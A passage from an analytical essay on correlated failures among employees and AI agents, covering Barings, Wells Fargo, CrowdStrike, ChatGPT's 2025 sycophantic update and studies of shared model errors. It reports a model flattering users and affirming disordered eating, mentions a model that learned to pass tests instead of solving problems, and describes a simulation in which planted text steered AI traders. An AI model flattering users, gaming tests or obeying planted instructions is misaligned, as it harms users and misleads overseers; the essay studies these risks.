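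Leeson also sold options, which bring in money immediately but can lose far more later. Suppose a trader sells one person the right to buy a share from him at £100 and another the right to sell him a share at £100, charging £5 for each. If the price stays at £100, he keeps £10. If it moves to £70 or £130, he loses £20, and if it rises to £300, he loses £190. His gain can never exceed £10, but his loss has no upper limit because the share price has none. Leeson reported no Nikkei options, but *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, puts his actual position at nearly 71,000 contracts worth about $6.7 billion.

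The bank had about £350 million of capital. Clarke's figures and those in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) give this timeline:

| Date | Cumulative hidden loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | over £20 million | 6% |
| End of 1994 | over £200 million | 57% |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million | 236% |
| After closing all positions | £927 million | 265% |

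Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994. But the Nikkei began to fall in mid-January, and in the last two weeks of February every market in which Leeson held open positions moved against him. A quarter of the gross losses came on a single day, roughly as much as he had lost in his first two and a half years. Leeson's losses, unlike theft from a till, had no daily limit, so even fairly quick detection could have come too late.

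The Bank of England called London's leading bankers together to arrange a rescue. They agreed to supply all the money Barings needed, but gave up when they could not cap the potential liability, according to The Independent's *Bank fails to rescue Barings*. The Dutch group ING later bought Barings for £1.

The official inquiry, by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, blamed a "virtual total failure" of risk management and controls, not the complexity of the trades. Internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office, but Barings failed to act. Managers had also not questioned how supposedly riskless trading could produce such large profits. The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, partly because legal obstacles kept it from seeing documents in Singapore. Singapore's own inspectors were harsher on the managers.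 According to The Independent, they concluded that the managers could have stayed ignorant only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth".

The losses at Barings were neither bounded nor recoverable, and the bank could not measure them. Its draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, but Leeson had hidden £185 million of losses that year. These losses did not require correlated failures among employees.

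An expected-loss calculation could still have justified better controls. If a separate settlement manager in Singapore had cost £100,000 a year, the post would have paid for itself by removing a 1 in 9,270 yearly chance of losing £927 million. But a bank that had never suffered such a loss had no record from which to estimate that chance.

### How sales targets correlated thousands of small frauds

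No single branch employee could have ruined Wells Fargo. Its retail division, the Community Bank, set targets for how many accounts, cards and other products each branch sold. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that senior managers often expected only half the regions to meet these targets. The managers ranked regions and districts against one another, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they sold too little.

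Some employees met the targets by opening accounts without the customer's consent. A new account counted fully only if it held money, so they moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, a practice the bank called simulated funding. They also entered false phone numbers to stop the bank from contacting customers who might complain. Others used accounts in relatives' names. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Worthless accounts from one year raised the base for the next year's target, so employees had to open even more of them.

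The timing shows the shared cause. Each January the bank raised its daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January, and every January from 2008 the share of new accounts that customers put money into was below the annual average. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as the targets became harder to meet, and rose above 95% by 2016 after the bank eased the pressure. Reported allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee.

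Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. Over roughly the same period, at least 30% of the division's staff left every year, for all reasons, and the misconduct continued with their replacements. Firing people works when the individual is the cause, but here each new recruit faced the same targets. Employees also brought methods from one branch to another. One manager on the East Coast described learning an improper sales technique on the West Coast.

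Senior managers reasoned much as the retail chain did about its clerks. They called products that customers didn't want "slippage" and regarded some of it as a cost of doing business. One of their staff warned that overly strict enforcement would make employees attempt fewer sales, which is close to McKenzie's point that fraud controls also drive away honest customers. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the division dismissed about 1% of its employees each year for such violations, he took this as evidence that the other 99% behaved properly, and in 2015 he wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic."

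As the directors pointed out, the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and dismissing 1% every year meant that more than 1% cheated over time. Treating the dismissals as independent events was a more basic mistake. Internal investigators had already identified the common cause in an August 2004 report, which described employees who felt unable to meet their targets without cheating. The investigators recommended reducing or dropping the targets, and noted that two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their incentive schemes. The directors found no evidence that the recommendation reached more senior managers.

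Even the dismissal figures suggest correlation. The bank recorded 935 departures over sales misconduct in 2011, 1,142 in 2012, 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015, in a division of roughly 100,000 people. If employees had cheated and been caught independently, the standard deviation between years would have been about 33. It was about 182, more than five times as large, which implies a correlation between employees of only r = 0.0003. That estimate is rough, because changes in monitoring also affected the counts. It probably understates the influence of the sales targets, which were in force in all four years and so raised every count without making the counts differ.

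### What the small frauds cost Wells Fargo

In September 2016 the bank estimated that about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit cards may have been unauthorised, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million for Widespread Illegal Practice*. A year later Wells Fargo extended the review to cover January 2009 to September 2016 and raised the total to 3.5 million. About 190,000 of these accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded $6.1 million, or about $32 per account. Glazer (2017), in *Wells Fargo Raises Its Tally of Fake Accounts*, reported that it also promised $910,000 for unauthorised bill-payment services.

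Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the authorities in Los Angeles in 2016. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* records that the bank agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion more to settle the investigations. Together, these payments were about 450 times the refunds.

This ratio exaggerates how quickly the harm to customers grew, because fines are meant to punish and the refunds leave out damaged credit ratings and the misuse of personal information. But it fairly reflects the bank's own miscalculation, since its lawyers had expected relatively modest costs. If the same frauds had been scattered among unrelated banks, each bank could probably have dismissed the culprit and refunded the customer. Wells Fargo's costs instead grew faster than the number of frauds, and one of the prosecutors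 justified the $3 billion by the "size, scope and duration" of the misconduct.

The Federal Reserve also stopped the bank from growing in February 2018 by capping its total assets at $1.95 trillion until the bank improved its governance and risk management. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment unprecedented. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years later, and ended the remaining parts of the enforcement action on 5 March 2026. Wells Fargo recovered, unlike Barings, but losses that its managers had considered tolerable had done it serious harm.

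### Limits in place of tolerance

After Barings, the Board of Banking Supervision called the separation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. When duties are separated, a trader who wants to hide a loss needs a settlement clerk's help, and the clerk gains little from the trade and may report it. Banks also limit the size of the position one trader may hold. Leeson had limits on paper, so the important part of the remedy was having independent risk staff enforce them.

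Mandatory leave also makes concealment harder. The Federal Reserve advised US banks in 1996 to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks each year. A colleague who takes over the desk tends to discover a fraud that needs daily attention.

Capital rules deal with the losses that these controls miss. Basel II, a set of international standards agreed in 2004, requires banks to hold capital against operational risk. *Operational losses* (Morat, 2017) defines this as losses from failures of people, processes and systems, and from external events. Capital helps a bank survive a larger loss, but it does not limit how large a loss can be. Some banks also looked for insurance. Euromoney's *Trading losses* describes how an underwriter at Lloyd's of London created a policy for unauthorised trading after clients asked for catastrophe cover.

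Wells Fargo needed a different remedy because its problem was a shared incentive. It abolished product sales targets in its branches from October 2016 and began automatically emailing customers whenever somebody opened an account in their name. It also moved thousands of risk staff out of the business units they oversaw.

None of this makes banks safe from their employees. Jérôme Kerviel cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, and Kweku Adoboli cost UBS about $2.3 billion in 2011, though both banks survived. Both traders had worked in support departments and knew how the checks operated.

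Losses caused by staff can therefore be unlimited and correlated, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean employers should tolerate such losses from AI. Once the assumptions had visibly failed, banks and regulators restricted what one person could do and changed the incentives that many people shared. They often acted late. Barings ignored its auditors' advice for months, and Wells Fargo kept its targets for 12 years after its investigators had questioned them. An employer that learned from these banks would limit the authority of its AI agents, including their access to systems and money, before it had a scandal.

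### Why a second employee is a better check than a second copy

Separation of duties depends on two people being unlikely to fail together. Suppose 1% of traders would falsify a record and 1% of settlement clerks would let it pass. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 pair out of 10,000, so the second person makes an undetected fraud 100 times less likely. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail in about 11 pairs out of 10,000, and the second person makes an undetected fraud only about nine times less likely. With a correlation of 1, the second person adds no protection.

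Employees differ in their motives, knowledge and willingness to report problems. At Wells Fargo, regional leaders who had to meet the targets argued against them for years, and many regions did not copy the most aggressive practices. At Barings, an executive named Hawes became worried about unexplained figures and travelled to Singapore on 6 February 1995, as The Independent reported. He did not share Leeson's reasons for hiding the losses or know where they were, but he was too late to save the bank.

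Two copies of one AI model may lack some of these differences. If an employer makes one copy the trader and another the settlement clerk, they will have different instructions and documents but the same weights, so an error that looks reasonable to one may look reasonable to the other. Mandatory leave has the same weakness, because a replacement copy may be just as inclined to continue the concealment, especially if it inherits the first copy's notes.

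Willingness to report matters most when many people witness the same misconduct. If each of 100 employees independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 3% chance but always act alike, the chance that any of them reports it is still 3%. Copies do better than employees if the model reliably reports misconduct, because every copy would then report it, even in offices where human employees would be afraid to speak.

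Human witnesses are less independent than this calculation assumes, because sharing an employer and a bonus scheme can greatly reduce their independence. In the Chartered Management Institute's interview *Nick Leeson*, Leeson said that his colleagues' mistakes also went into the hidden account and that everybody became comfortable with it. He has an obvious interest in blaming the office culture, but the description of Wells Fargo's branches is similar.

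Employees seldom lose all their independence, and people at other firms do not share the same pressures. Leeson worked only for Barings, so its competitors did not have the same trader, and one of them could buy what remained of the bank. If many banks gave his job to copies of one model, a common fault could affect all of them in the same week. An employer can restore some independence by using a different developer's model to check the first, provided the two models make different mistakes.

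## Two faulty updates: CrowdStrike in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2025

Wells Fargo took years to drop its sales targets, but a software company can often remove a fault from every copy of its product within hours. A defender of AI agents could therefore call a shared fault an advantage, since engineers can find it once and repair it everywhere. In the worked comparison, the clerks' unrelated errors cost $1 million every year. If the copies' fault appears early and the developer repairs it after the first $1 million of damage, then over ten years the clerks' errors cost $10 million and the copies' fault costs $1 million.

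That saving depends on how much damage the fault does before the repair takes effect. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. But both faults had also arrived in an update, because a company that can change every copy at once can spread a fault that way as well as repair one.

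### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. It uses a sensor installed on each machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out content files, which list new patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to detect, but in July 2024 it did not release these files in stages.

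CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to read a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

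The developers had tested the feature with 12 automated cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new file against the definition, which did list 21 fields, so the file passed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists four earlier content releases for the feature, between 5 March and 24 April, all without trouble. The fault had been on customers' machines for months by then. As with the copies' ten clean years, this record proved little, because the triggering condition had not yet occurred.

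CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that were online then and ran version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's sensor could receive it. It still crashed more than 8.5 million of them, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Mac and Linux computers kept running, so a company that used a mix of systems had some protection.

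### Why recovery took days

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The sensor loads early in startup to catch malicious software that runs before ordinary programs, so a machine with the faulty file could crash before anyone could use it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes computers stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. These computers could not reliably download a correction, so technicians at first had to repair them manually.

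CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each, and manufacturers $6 million. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* lists the largest losses by sector as $1.94 billion in health care, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. Even if every crashed machine had belonged to one of these companies, the loss would average about $635 per machine. The true average was probably higher, since many of the machines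 belonged to organisations outside the estimate.

Parametrix, which itself sells insurance against cloud outages, expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. That would leave at least $4.3 billion uninsured, because many companies had policies with large deductibles and low limits. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube separately estimated insured losses across the whole cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gorelick (2024) also reported that the vast majority of the damage would be uninsured. CrowdStrike's standard contracts limit its liability, and at the end of July it held $4.0 billion in cash, less than the estimated losses of those large customers alone. CrowdStrike survived, but its customers probably bore most of the cost.

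Most of this loss occurred because withdrawing the faulty file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Suppose, for illustration, that the average machine was out of use for 48 hours and that losses grew steadily over that time. If every machine had instead recovered as soon as CrowdStrike withdrew the file, the loss would have been at most 1.3/48 of $5.4 billion, or about $146 million.

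The repair of the underlying fault is much better evidence for the objection. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check that compares the number of fields in a definition with the number the code supplies. They used it to confirm that no other feature had the same mismatch on any operating system, and put it into regular use on 27 July. They also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike says that this failure cannot recur. By contrast, Kerviel and Adoboli caused losses similar to those at Barings at other banks years later.

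### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version, and it completed the change the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

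The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them in several ways, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

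Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions that measure ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

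OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in wide use for roughly four days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used it on those days. Nobody has published a count of the people the faulty version harmed. If it had seriously harmed one in a million weekly users, it would have harmed 500 people.

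The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first account rather thin (Willison, 2025), but he likened the second to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison makes the repair sound somewhat better than it was. CrowdStrike could count the fields and prove that they now matched, but OpenAI had no similar check for excessive agreement. It restored an older model instead of correcting the new one, and it had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. A rollback removes whatever the latest update added, but it leaves any fault that both versions share.

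Still, within days, ordinary users exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch.

### What releasing to 1% of users first can prevent

The harm a fault does before its withdrawal can be estimated as:

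Harm = copies exposed × harm per copy per hour × hours until withdrawal

Suppose a developer has one million copies in use, a new fault costs $2 per copy per hour, and the developer needs five hours to notice it and withdraw the update. If the developer updates every copy at once, the harm is 1,000,000 × $2 × 5, or $10 million. In a staged release, the developer updates a small share of the copies first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If it starts with 1% of the copies and again needs five hours, the harm is $100,000.

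The same reduction at CrowdStrike would have meant about 85,000 crashed computers instead of 8.5 million, and a loss of about $54 million to the largest companies. The loss might well have been smaller, because an airline that loses one computer in a hundred can probably keep flying. CrowdStrike's new file crashed machines almost immediately, so releasing it to a small group first would have revealed the fault. The company now releases content files in stages and lets customers decide when to accept them.

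Suppose a less obvious fault goes unnoticed until the updated copies have run for a total of one million copy-hours, and the developer then needs four hours to withdraw the update. If all one million copies are updated at once, they reach that total in one hour, and the harm is again $10 million. If only 10,000 copies are updated first, they take 100 hours, and the harm is 10,000 × $2 × 104, or $2.08 million. The first stage now reduces the harm by a factor of about five, not 100. If the developer allowed only two days for that stage, it would miss the fault and update the remaining copies, and the harm would be the full $10 million.

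| Type of fault | Harm if all copies change at once | Harm if 1% change first |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, withdrawn after 5 hours | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Noticed after one million copy-hours, first stage long enough | $10 million | $2.08 million |
| Noticed after one million copy-hours, first stage of two days | $10 million | $10 million |
| Dormant for 30 days, first stage of one week | $10 million | $10 million |

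Staged release gives no protection in the last case, because all one million copies already have the fault when the trigger occurs. If a shared trigger occurs at random about once a year, a one-week first stage has only about a 2% chance of catching it. For an even chance, the first stage would have to last about 36 weeks. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a model might be obsolete before such a trial ended.

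CrowdStrike's fault was dormant in this way. The company released new sensor versions in stages, but the miscount in version 7.11 caused no trouble at any stage because no content file yet used the 21st field. Releasing the July file in stages would have helped only because the trigger was in the file itself. It would not have helped if the trigger had been a date or an attacker's message that reached every machine on the same morning. Some faults also depend on the number of copies. A few thousand trading agents that all react to a rumour in the same way may hardly move a market, while a million could cause a crash.

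OpenAI's A/B test failed for a different reason. The fault was probably present in the small test group, but the company measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery is likely to improve that measure. Its testers' vague unease was better evidence. The first stage of a release therefore needs someone to look for harm in ways that the fault does not distort.

### When the objection holds

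On 14 July 2026, OpenAI accidentally directed ChatGPT's web traffic to too few of its servers. Users saw errors from about 4:39 pm Pacific time, and service recovered by about 5:19 pm after engineers reversed the change (OpenAI, 2026). The fault was obvious and quickly reversed, and most users could try again later. An employer can reasonably tolerate faults like this one, and may even prefer them to clerks' scattered errors, because each of those needs its own correction.

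The objection holds when a fault is visible and quick to repair, and the harm can be undone. A payroll agent that duplicates every payment might meet all three conditions if the bank can reverse the transfers. An agent that sends every employee's medical records to strangers would meet only the first two. When harm cannot be undone, a quick repair limits the number of victims but doesn't help those already harmed, so the developer has to find the fault before release or limit what each copy can do.

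### The overlapping outages of September 2026

A company that depends on one AI model could keep a rival's model in reserve to use while the first developer makes repairs. On the morning of 3 September 2026, however, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at once. AI outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail together.

No common cause has been confirmed for the outages, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI attributed the first of two disruptions to a routing error that began at about 7:43 am Pacific time. Grok and Claude had both begun to fail at around 6:30 am, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected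 Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, under contracts worth $1.25 billion a month, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026). A shared data centre could explain the Grok and Claude outages, but Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis failure affected Claude. ITPro reported speculation that users of Grok and Claude then overloaded ChatGPT.

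Chance may also explain part of the overlap. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), Claude had 39 days in the first quarter of 2026 on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems, and ChatGPT had two. If these days were independent, both services would have one on the same date about once a quarter. The Grok and Claude outages started at almost the same time, which is harder to attribute to chance. A customer who wants a backup model should therefore ask which data centres it runs in and whether it could handle a sudden influx of users from rival services.

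## Experiments on how often AI models fail together

A backup model is useful only if it works when the first model fails, and a copy that checks another copy's work is useful only if it catches errors the other missed. The worked comparison used invented values of the correlation r. Researchers have tried to measure the real values, usually by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. This is easy to do, but the results are hard to interpret.

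### Copies of one model

Most of these experiments compare different models, so they provide little evidence about copies of the same model. A few researchers have instead asked one model the same question many times. Since copies have the same weights, two answers from one model are equivalent to one answer from each of two copies.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drank. Fifteen openly available models answered 529 questions hundreds of times each, giving 2.51 million answers in all. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 has an error of −2. They then split each error into a part common to all of that model's answers to the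 question and a remainder that differs from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of the common part across questions, and B is the average variance of the remainder, the correlation between two copies is:

r = A / (A + B)

The result was 0.906. Averaging the answers of N copies reduces B to B/N but leaves A unchanged, so 30 copies were equivalent to only 1.10 independent agents. A typical team of 30 had an error 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the answers had scattered evenly around the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Two rounds of discussion, in which copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, removed 93% of their initial disagreement but almost none of the common error.

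For any one question, however, the copies' answers scattered independently around the same wrong answer. The figure of 0.906 therefore applies only when every copy faces the same question, and a company's agents usually face different ones. If any two copies have the same question 1% of the time and unrelated questions otherwise, r falls to about 0.009, and 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 109 independent agents instead of roughly one. Varied work protects an employer until every copy faces the same question at once, as might happen after a change in tax law.

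Correlations are also high when answers are either right or wrong. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. The median correlation between runs was 0.744. At that correlation, if a model fails a fifth of its problems, a second copy has about an 80% chance of failing a problem that the first copy failed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports similar results for models that rate the same item repeatedly. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and for the least correlated model, twenty ratings raised the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

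These tasks were short. Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes answers less random than usual. On longer tasks, copies seem to differ more. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and measured how much of the error was consistent and how much varied between samples. The share that varied grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

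This is the best evidence that copies might fail more like a human workforce, since agents increasingly do long tasks. But copies can fail in different ways and still all fail. If 10,000 copies each damage a payroll system differently, the employer has just as many damaged payrolls, with more kinds of damage to repair. Hägele and colleagues also worry that consistent errors would dominate when developers train a model towards a badly specified goal. Kokotajlo's cheating programmer, which learned to pass tests instead of solving problems, may be an example.

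### Different models

The largest comparison of different models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

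| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more often on questions they both got wrong. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

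The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It doesn't measure how likely one model is to fail when another has failed. An employer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both are wrong. Agreement on the same wrong answer makes things worse, because a checker that reaches a different wrong answer still flags a problem.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared probability forecasts from three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some of the models had probably seen the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions on which this seemed likely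 raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

The comparison with people is doubtful because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% would both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although they share no fault except ignorance. Part of the 0.77 must come from including the same outcome in every model's error, and a fair comparison would require calculating human errors the same way. The three models are also old. Still, a company that had bet on all three forecasts would mostly have lost its bets on the same questions.

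### Shared faults or hard questions?

The main criticism of this research is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. Two models with no training data or design in common each get 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones wrong, and on any particular question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong half the time overall, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 25% of the questions. Both are wrong on 41% of them (half of 0.1² plus half of 0.9²), which gives a correlation of 0.64.

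Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on newer versions of the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a criticism of his own results. The researchers used a formula from the study of school examinations:

Chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also capture which wrong answers were tempting. They then subtracted the formula's prediction from each actual result and measured the correlation of the differences.

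The models looked strongly correlated when the analysis ignored question difficulty. When it included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly on both leaderboards and became slightly negative for some pairs. On this reading, most of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found reflected how hard the questions were and how tempting certain wrong answers were.

But a second experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens that conclusion. They applied the formula to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. The formula estimates a question's difficulty from how many models miss it, so if every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it are simply counted as hard. The researchers saw the same effect with 57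 simpler models they had trained to predict people's incomes. Models of one type seemed independent until the comparison included other types.

They also proved that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of joint failure. If the formula gives every question a separate difficulty for each model, for example, no correlation remains. An analyst therefore has to decide how much agreement to count as normal before measuring the excess. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models really share faults. They concluded that some models on the Hugging Face leaderboard do, because the models fell into groups that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

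*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a partial reply. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' errors to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than this estimate predicted. However, the correction uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't fully remove the effect of questions that most models get wrong.

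### Why the cause matters for the remedy

An employer deciding whether to tolerate failures can ignore much of this dispute. In the example of the easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 41% of the test whatever the explanation. If a difficult tax question reaches 10,000 copies and each makes a $10,000 error, the company from the worked comparison loses $100 million and closes, even if the copies failed only because the question was hard. Jo and colleagues' criticism applies to claims that models agree too much, and it doesn't change the number of joint failures.

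The cause matters when the employer looks for a remedy. A different supplier's model helps with one of the causes below, but another copy of the same model would help with none.

| Cause of the joint failure | Does another supplier's model help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one developer's training | Yes, usually | Retraining the model |
| Gap in data that all developers use | Very little | Collecting new data |
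| Task too hard for current models | Very little | A human expert, or declining the task |
| False information that reaches every agent | Very little | An independent source of information |

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically part of why models fail together. Training involves some randomness, so retraining a model on the same data gives a slightly different model. Several retrained models are unlikely to all repeat an error caused by that randomness. But suppose a lender's data happen to include nobody from a small group of reliable borrowers. Every model trained on that data may reject the whole group, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from people who don't repay. Only more data can fix this. Lowering the chance of such a gap from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes about twice as much data. The proof concerns simple yes-or-no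 classifiers, but large language models also learn from much of the same public text as one another.

### When every agent reads the same false news

A simulation by Ross and colleagues shows how shared information can make agents fail together. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of the remaining part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging over a crowd of them reduces the variance no more than averaging over about two independent traders would.

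The researchers then built a small market in which AI traders traded an asset alongside traders who placed random orders. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders with accurate information brought the price closer to the true value, because they bought when the price was below it and sold when the price was above it.

In another version, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

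Random traders don't read the news, so false news cannot mislead them. The experiment did not include human traders reading the same comments, and they might have done as badly. The comments also contained an instruction, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would obey planted text. But an attacker could plant such text in practice, and an employer whose agents all read one data feed has the same weakness. The market was also much simpler than a real one, with a single asset whose true value the traders could not affect.

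### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

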